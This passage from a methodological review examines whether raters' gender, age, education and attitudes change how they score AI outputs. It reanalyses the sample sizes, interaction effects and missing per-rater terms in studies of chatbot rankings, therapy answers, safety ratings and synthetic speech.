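The figure of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the main effect. Gelman (2023) later explained that the factor can fall to 4 or even 1. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types and gives a recommended sample size for each. In the table below, A's average lead is always 0.4 points, the differences have a standard deviation of one point, and half of the raters are women. Detecting the average lead with 80% power takes about 50 raters.

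| A's lead among men | A's lead among women | Difference | Raters for 80% power to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 788 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | about 200 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 52 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 | about 24 |

This is more encouraging than the figure of 16 suggests, because with groups of equal size, a panel large enough to detect A's average lead is also large enough to detect a gender difference that makes one gender prefer B. The panel will probably miss a difference that changes the size of the lead without reversing it.

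Unequal groups are much less informative. For five teenagers and 45 adults, the standard error of the difference in leads is 3.3 times that of the average lead, compared with twice for two equal groups. Combining attributes also leaves few people in each group. Two genders, five age bands and two levels of education make 20 cells, so a panel of 50 averages 2.5 people per cell.

A model can still produce a confident estimate for a tiny group. Homan and colleagues estimated that raters of "Other" race were 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give an answer other than "safe", with a 96% probability that the difference was real. The category had seven members: four Middle Eastern or North African people, two who preferred not to state their race and one who chose "Other". Because the category combines these different groups, the estimate does not clearly apply to any wider population.

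Some researchers use a statistical prior that pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero. This makes estimates more stable, but an effect may disappear only because there was too little data to support it. Maurer and colleagues used such a prior on a toxicity dataset with 4,309 annotators, whom they randomly split into two equal groups. Only about half of the effects that stood out appeared in both groups, although the groups had similar demographics and rated the same comments.

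### Answers from therapists and language models

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, used a cumulative link mixed model to test whether raters' backgrounds affected their ratings of answers from therapists and AI. They took 90 questions from a website where licensed therapists answer the public, and had ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama answer each one too. Each of 150 users read three questions, one for each language model, and rated both answers on five-point scales for clarity, support, respect and other qualities. The users weren't told that some answers came from AI, and they rated the AI answers higher on every dimension.

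The outcome in the regression was the language model's rating minus the therapist's, from −4 to 4. Each demographic coefficient therefore tests a group-by-system interaction.

Wang and colleagues report that gender, age and education did not significantly predict this difference. They published no coefficients or intervals for these attributes, so readers cannot tell how large an effect is compatible with the data. The model also included race and US state, and state alone can add dozens of coefficients to an analysis of 150 people.

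Experience of therapy as a client did predict the ratings, and its effect depended on which model had written the answer. The published coefficients give these log odds of a rating more favourable to the AI, relative to ChatGPT's answers as judged by people who had never had therapy:

| Rater's experience of therapy | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.16 |
| Under a year | −1.52 | −0.93 |

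Wang and colleagues write that people with less than a year of therapy "consistently" rated AI answers lower. But their coefficient of −1.52 applies only to ChatGPT, the baseline category. For Gemini, the interaction of 1.75 more than offsets it, so people with under a year of therapy were slightly more favourable than people with none. Similarly, Gemini did worse than ChatGPT among people who had never had therapy, but not among those with under a year.

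The other significant interaction suggests that people with more than ten years of therapy especially liked Llama's answers. They made up 6% of the sample, or nine people, and each judged one Llama answer. The coefficient of 2.56 has a standard error of 0.93, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2 to 81. The model also had no random intercept for the question, so a few unusually good Llama answers or poor therapist answers could have contributed to the result. Wang and colleagues did not fit the model to a second sample of 23 licensed therapists because the estimates would have been too unstable.

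### Attractiveness ratings from people and AI models

A much larger study instead used AI scores to predict human ratings. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, used an existing set of 102 face photographs that 2,513 people had rated from 1 to 7. They had Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok rate the same faces, and tested whether each model's scores matched some groups' ratings more closely than others'. QOVES, a company that sells personalised beauty advice, ran the study.

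For each AI model, a regression predicted each individual human rating from the AI's average score for that face. It included interactions between the AI score and the rater's sex, age and sexual preference. It also had random intercepts for raters and faces, and a random slope that let the link between AI and human scores vary from rater to rater.

Men's ratings followed the AI scores slightly less closely than women's for all four models. When Claude scored one face a point higher than another, the gap between men's ratings of the two faces was 0.08 points smaller than the gap between women's. For GPT, the difference was 0.12 points. Men may have ranked the faces in the same order as women but used a narrower part of the scale, which would also produce smaller gaps. When Grandas and colleagues measured agreement directly, women agreed slightly more with the models on the order of the faces,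 but men agreed slightly more on the actual scores.

Age made a significant difference only for Claude. For each additional point Claude gave, a rater's score rose by an estimated 0.002 points less per year of the rater's age, or only 0.06 points less for someone 30 years older. Grandas and colleagues tested about 20 interactions without correcting for multiple comparisons, and this one (p = 0.013) would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. They advise caution about all of these interactions because they made no correction and because their raters were mostly young and female.

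## What studies have found about gender, age and education

Age affects how people rate AI outputs more clearly than gender does, and few studies have tested education. When researchers find a difference on a five-point scale, it is usually between a tenth and a third of a point. Several prominent results come from analyses that treated repeated ratings as independent, so some of them may be due to chance. Much of the older evidence concerns text that people wrote, such as Reddit comments and office emails, and may not apply to chatbots.

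### Age and the ranking of chatbots

The largest of these studies is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which introduced an evaluation method called HUMAINE. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed chatbots. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better chatbot or declared a tie, once overall and once for each of four qualities, such as communication style. The study had 23,404 participants in the US and UK, who compared 28 models from 2025.

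The researchers ranked the models within each demographic group and measured how far each model's rank was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.3 across ethnic groups and 1.5 across political groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among younger people and tenth among older people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, ranked first among older people in both countries. A panel of young Americans would therefore have picked a different winner, so the age groups differed in which models they preferred, not just in how severely they rated them (a group-by-system interaction).

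Some of the movement in ranks is noise. A typical demographic group supplied about 2,200 comparisons, so the average model appeared in about 160. A win rate based on 160 comparisons has a standard error of about four percentage points, and models closer together than that will often swap places by chance. The researchers acknowledge that many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Even groups with identical preferences would show some average shift, and a team could estimate its size by shuffling participants' ages at random and recalculating the ranks. But the groups were of similar size, so noise should affect all three attributes about equally, and it does not easily explain why the shift for age was about twice as large as the others.

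The analysis has no term for individual participants. This would normally be a serious fault, but it matters little here because participants made barely more than one comparison each on average (119,890 judgments at five per comparison, or just under 24,000 comparisons).

A bigger problem is that participants chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, their rankings could differ because some models are better at some subjects, even if everyone applied the same standards. That doesn't matter to a company that wants to know which chatbot older users prefer in practice, but a team checking its raters for bias needs to know whether people judge the same output differently.

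HUMAINE provides no evidence about gender or education, because the researchers did not use either to define their groups. They suggest both for future work. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and benefits if evaluation teams conclude that they need demographically balanced samples. The researchers have released the data, so others can check the result.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

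*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) compared men with women. It reanalysed about 1,300 human comparisons of nine AI models' answers to personal dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you are short yourself. The participants included 113 women and 93 men.

The rankings varied widely between demographic groups. The rank of one model, Qwen1.5-110B, had a variance of 6.13 across groups, close to the 6.67 expected if its rank in each group were drawn at random from 1 to 9. Either the groups disagreed about this model almost completely, or the rankings were too noisy to show much.

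Noise could plausibly explain at least some of the differences. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American participants, but only 26 participants were American. At about six comparisons each, they would have made around 160 comparisons in total. Wang and colleagues ranked the models by comparing eight of them with a ninth, fixed reference model, which leaves about 20 American comparisons per model. A win rate based on 20 comparisons has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The men and women supplied more data, but the difference between their win rates for a single model would still have a standard error of about eight percentage points.

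The paper reports the rankings by group without confidence intervals or significance tests, so they cannot show whether men and women prefer different models. It explains the national difference by saying that British participants were more empathetic and therefore liked Qwen1.5-110B less, but its own table shows higher empathy scores for the Americans.

### Safety and toxicity

Two studies of harmful content have stronger designs because their statistical models account for consistent differences between individual raters. Homan and colleagues had 252 paid raters in the US and India judge 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters made more than 101,000 judgments, about 400 each.

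The statistical model places every judgment on an underlying scale of perceived risk, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise in a single judgment. The table converts the published estimates to that scale, using those from the version of the model that gives each attribute a single effect for everybody. The last column shows how often the first group in each row would call a conversation unsafe if the second group would do so 30% of the time.

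| Comparison | Difference in perceived risk | 95% interval | Chance of "unsafe", against 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 | 38% |
| High school or less and college | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.58 | 40% |
| Generation Z and Generation X or older | 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.71 | 52% |

Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, and this is the only one of the three differences that is clearly above zero. One sentence in the results gives the opposite direction for age, but it contradicts the coefficients and the discussion.

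Homan and colleagues' data are compatible with either no effect of education on safety ratings or a substantial one. They describe education as largely unrelated to the ratings, but their estimate for education is slightly larger than their estimate for gender, and its interval extends to 0.58, as large as the difference between the generations. They did report an effect among Indigenous raters, where people with a high school education or less seemed much more likely to call a conversation unsafe, but there were only ten Indigenous raters and the 95% interval includes no effect.

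The data cleaning may also have hidden some differences. The researchers removed 31 raters as unreliable, and one of the signs that prompted a closer look was unusually frequent disagreement with other raters. They checked each case by hand before removing anyone, but a rule like this can still catch people who hold a minority view along with people who aren't paying attention.

The second study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had many more raters and far fewer ratings from each. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, on five-point scales. All the prompts were about gender, and the researchers chose a model without safety training so that some responses would be offensive.

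Men rated the responses 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. These percentages are probably changes in odds, the usual output of the ordinal regression that Ali and colleagues used. If so, the toxicity difference is only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Gender had no significant effect on the other three dimensions.

People aged 51 to 60 found the responses 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. If this figure is also a change in odds, the difference is about 0.3 points. Age had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity or any other dimension. The model did not include education.

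In both studies, women judged AI outputs slightly more harmful than men did, although the difference in the first study could be zero. Age mattered for safety ratings in the first study but not for toxicity ratings in the second. The first study's raters were contractors judging conversations on many topics, while the second study's were paid members of an online panel judging responses about gender. Either the raters or the material could explain why the age results differ.

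### Synthetic speech

*MOS-Bias* reports that men rated speech quality slightly higher than women did in an existing collection of nearly 5,000 clips from tests of speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. On a scale from 1 to 5, men gave an average of 2.988 and women 2.886, a gap of 0.10 points. The gap was 0.167 for the worst clips and only 0.030 for the best, so the average difference between the best and worst clips was about 0.14 points larger for women. This could slightly change the gap between two systems' scores, but it would rarely change which one scores higher.

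The researchers used Welch's t-test and reported p = 4.58 × 10⁻¹⁷. That figure matches a test on 39,365 separate ratings rather than on one average per listener. The paper does not give the number of listeners, so readers cannot work out the right p-value. If ratings by the same listener correlated at 0.1, the gap would not be significant with fewer than about 225 listeners.

The gap appeared at every level of quality and for both male and female speakers. This consistency adds only limited support, because the ratings all came from one pool of listeners. If the men in that pool happened to be lenient, they would probably be lenient with every kind of clip. The gap of a tenth of a point may well be real, but the published test greatly overstates the evidence for it.

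### A study where the groups looked alike

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found little difference between demographic groups in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They had a language model generate everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. For example, a manager who fears layoffs can admit this fear to the team or hide it. They kept the 2,262 dilemmas that passed checks by human annotators. Ten people from a pool of 550 judged each dilemma.

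Men and women chose the action that showed the trait at almost the same rate:

| Trait | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% |

Age made slightly more difference. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. A test that treated every choice as independent would give p ≈ 0.001 for the difference between the youngest group and everyone else. But each person made about 40 choices, and even a correlation of 0.05 between the choices of the same person would raise p to about 0.06.

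Taubenfeld and colleagues call the rates consistent across groups. This describes the averages fairly, but averages over many dilemmas can hide disagreement about particular ones. Participants chose what a person should do rather than scoring an AI system's answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about how people rate AI outputs. The breakdown covers age, gender and nationality, but not education.

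### Ratings of text that people wrote

Pei and Jurgens provide the most useful earlier comparison because they studied several tasks in the same way. Their dataset, POPQUORN, includes offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments, politeness ratings of office emails, and answers to reading questions. They recruited a separate sample for each task, matched to the US population by sex, age and race.

Offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between levels of education. Compared with people aged 18 to 25, people aged 60 to 64 rated the same comments 0.31 points more offensive, and people over 65 rated them 0.12 points higher. People in their late twenties and thirties gave lower ratings than the youngest group, so ratings did not rise steadily with age.

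Results differed on the other tasks. Women rated emails slightly less polite than men did, by 0.04 points, and every older group rated them more polite than the youngest group did. Education mattered here, with college graduates rating emails less polite than people with a high school education did. On the reading questions, people in their forties and fifties did best, and graduate degrees were associated with higher accuracy.

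None of these regressions has a term for each rater, although each participant rated about 50 comments or emails. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the standard errors should be about 3.3 (√10.8) times larger. Each participant answered only about ten reading questions, so the factor for that task is about 1.7 at the same correlation.

The table applies these factors to the published z-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A result is significant at the 0.05 level if its z-statistic is at least 1.96 away from zero. The comparison groups are men, people aged 18 to 25 and people with a high school education.

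| Task | Group | Published z | z if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Women | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Offensiveness | Aged 60–64 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Offensiveness | Graduate degree | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Politeness | Women | −3.1 | −0.9 |
| Politeness | Aged 50–54 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Politeness | College degree | −9.4 | −2.9 |
| Reading questions | Women | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Reading questions | Aged 50–54 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
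| Reading questions | Graduate degree | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, but it is close to the 0.24 implied by Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of the offensiveness ratings. No demographic effect remained significant in that reanalysis.

The evidence that education affects politeness ratings is stronger. The difference between college graduates and people with a high school education is small, at 0.15 points, but it would stay significant unless the correlation exceeded about 0.45. It is one of the better-supported education effects in this literature. The results for the reading questions are borderline after the correction. Each regression also estimated 16 demographic coefficients, so a few could reach z = 2 by chance.

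Another apparent education effect lost statistical significance under closer analysis. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how closely crowd workers' text labels agreed with those of other human coders. Workers with at least a bachelor's degree agreed more, by 0.051 (p = 0.030). The estimate fell to 0.033 (p = 0.382) when the researchers compared people within the same labelling task, adjusted for political knowledge and news reading, and allowed for correlated results within each task.

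Both changes contributed. The estimate shrank by about a third, and its standard error grew from 0.023 to 0.037. The second result shows that the original p-value was poor evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect of education, because 0.051 is still well within its confidence interval.

### Whether demographics are the right variables

Even where groups differ on average, most of the variation is within them. In Homan and colleagues' safety study, raters with the same race, gender, age and education still differed from one another with a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the scale of perceived risk. The gap between men and women was 0.22, about a quarter of that. With other attributes equal, a randomly chosen woman would be more cautious than a randomly chosen man 57% of the time, and a member of Generation Z would be more cautious than someone from Generation X or older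 67% of the time. Knowing raters' gender would barely help a team predict how strict each one will be, and knowing their age would help only somewhat more.

Data from Ali and colleagues support the same conclusion. They measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was only 0.38 among women and the same among men.

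Attitudes and experiences sometimes predict ratings better than gender, age or education do. In Jiang and colleagues' study of sexist posts, several attitudes still predicted the labels after a correction for multiple tests, but gender did not. In the study comparing therapists' answers with AI answers, experience of therapy was a significant predictor, but gender, age and education were not. Homan and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 17,280 raters, in which people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to call posts toxic.

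Empathy may be another such variable. Participants in the dilemma study also completed a standard empathy questionnaire, and Wang and colleagues split them at the median score. High-empathy participants ranked Llama-3-70B first or second, although it came fifth overall. Low-empathy participants ranked Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Like the demographic rankings, these lack uncertainty intervals, but they are more reliable than a ranking based on 26 Americans because each half of the sample contains about a hundred people.

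Gender would be a poor substitute for measuring empathy directly. Women scored higher than men on both parts of the empathy questionnaire, averaging 3.00 against 2.87 for understanding other people's feelings and 3.18 against 2.97 for sharing them. These gaps are about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, so gender accounts for only 2% to 4% of the variation in empathy. If empathy drives people's preferences, comparing men with women would show little of its effect.

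Demographic attributes still have a practical advantage because a team can weight its panel to match census figures, such as how many people in a country are over 60 or have a degree. Censuses don't measure empathy or hostility to feminism. Questions about attitudes also take longer to answer, and the answers depend on how the questions are worded. A team therefore needs demographics to judge whether its average score would hold for the public, but it should also ask about relevant attitudes and experience if it wants to know why its raters disagree. For a chatbot, an obvious question is how often the rater already uses one.

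### Why some studies find effects and others do not

The studies of AI outputs, and the closest comparisons with them, differ in how many judgments each person made and whether the analysis allowed for individual raters:

| Study | Judgments per person | Term for each rater? | Gender | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* | About 1 | No, but little needed | Not tested | Rankings differ | Not tested |
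| Wang and colleagues | About 6 | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Homan and colleagues | About 400 | Yes | Small, uncertain | Younger people see more risk | Uncertain |
| Ali and colleagues | 5 | Yes | Toxicity and stereotypes | Helpfulness | Not tested |
| *MOS-Bias* | Not stated | No | Men 0.10 points higher | Not tested | Not tested |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | About 40 | No, averages only | Little difference | Little difference | Not tested |
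| Pei and Jurgens, offensiveness | 50 | No | None found | Over-60s higher, but uncertain | None found |

Some of the apparent contradictions between studies arise because annotators were rating different qualities. Ali and colleagues found that, among the same 1,095 people, gender affected ratings of toxicity but not helpfulness, while age affected ratings of helpfulness but not toxicity. Pei and Jurgens found that education affected ratings of politeness but not offensiveness. Finding no gender difference in fluency ratings therefore does not show that there would be none in safety ratings.

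Sample size also matters, especially the number of people. Homan and colleagues had more than 100,000 judgments, but their interval for gender includes zero because only 252 people made them. Ali and colleagues found a significant gender difference with about a twentieth as many judgments, all of toxicity, from more than 1,000 people.

The choice of statistical model can make an effect appear or disappear, as happened with the offensiveness ratings. Positive findings from analyses without a term for each rater deserve less weight than those from Homan and colleagues or Ali and colleagues. Informal claims of no difference, like the one based on Taubenfeld and colleagues' averages, also deserve less weight, because nobody has tested whether the remaining differences are too small to matter.

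Comparing the youngest and oldest raters is more likely to reveal a difference than comparing men and women, because raters' ages often span 40 years or more and people at the two ends may have very different experience of technology. Education is harder to study because online panels include few people with little schooling. In the dilemma study, for example, only 20 participants had no education beyond high school.

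These findings also suggest that the TestAgent check would probably have produced a non-significant result whether or not the volunteers' gender affected their ratings. If men and women differed by 0.1 points, as in the speech study, and the standard deviation was 0.84, a t-test on 31 men and 19 women would detect the difference about 7% of the time. It would detect a difference of 0.3 points, which is large for this literature, about 22% of the time.
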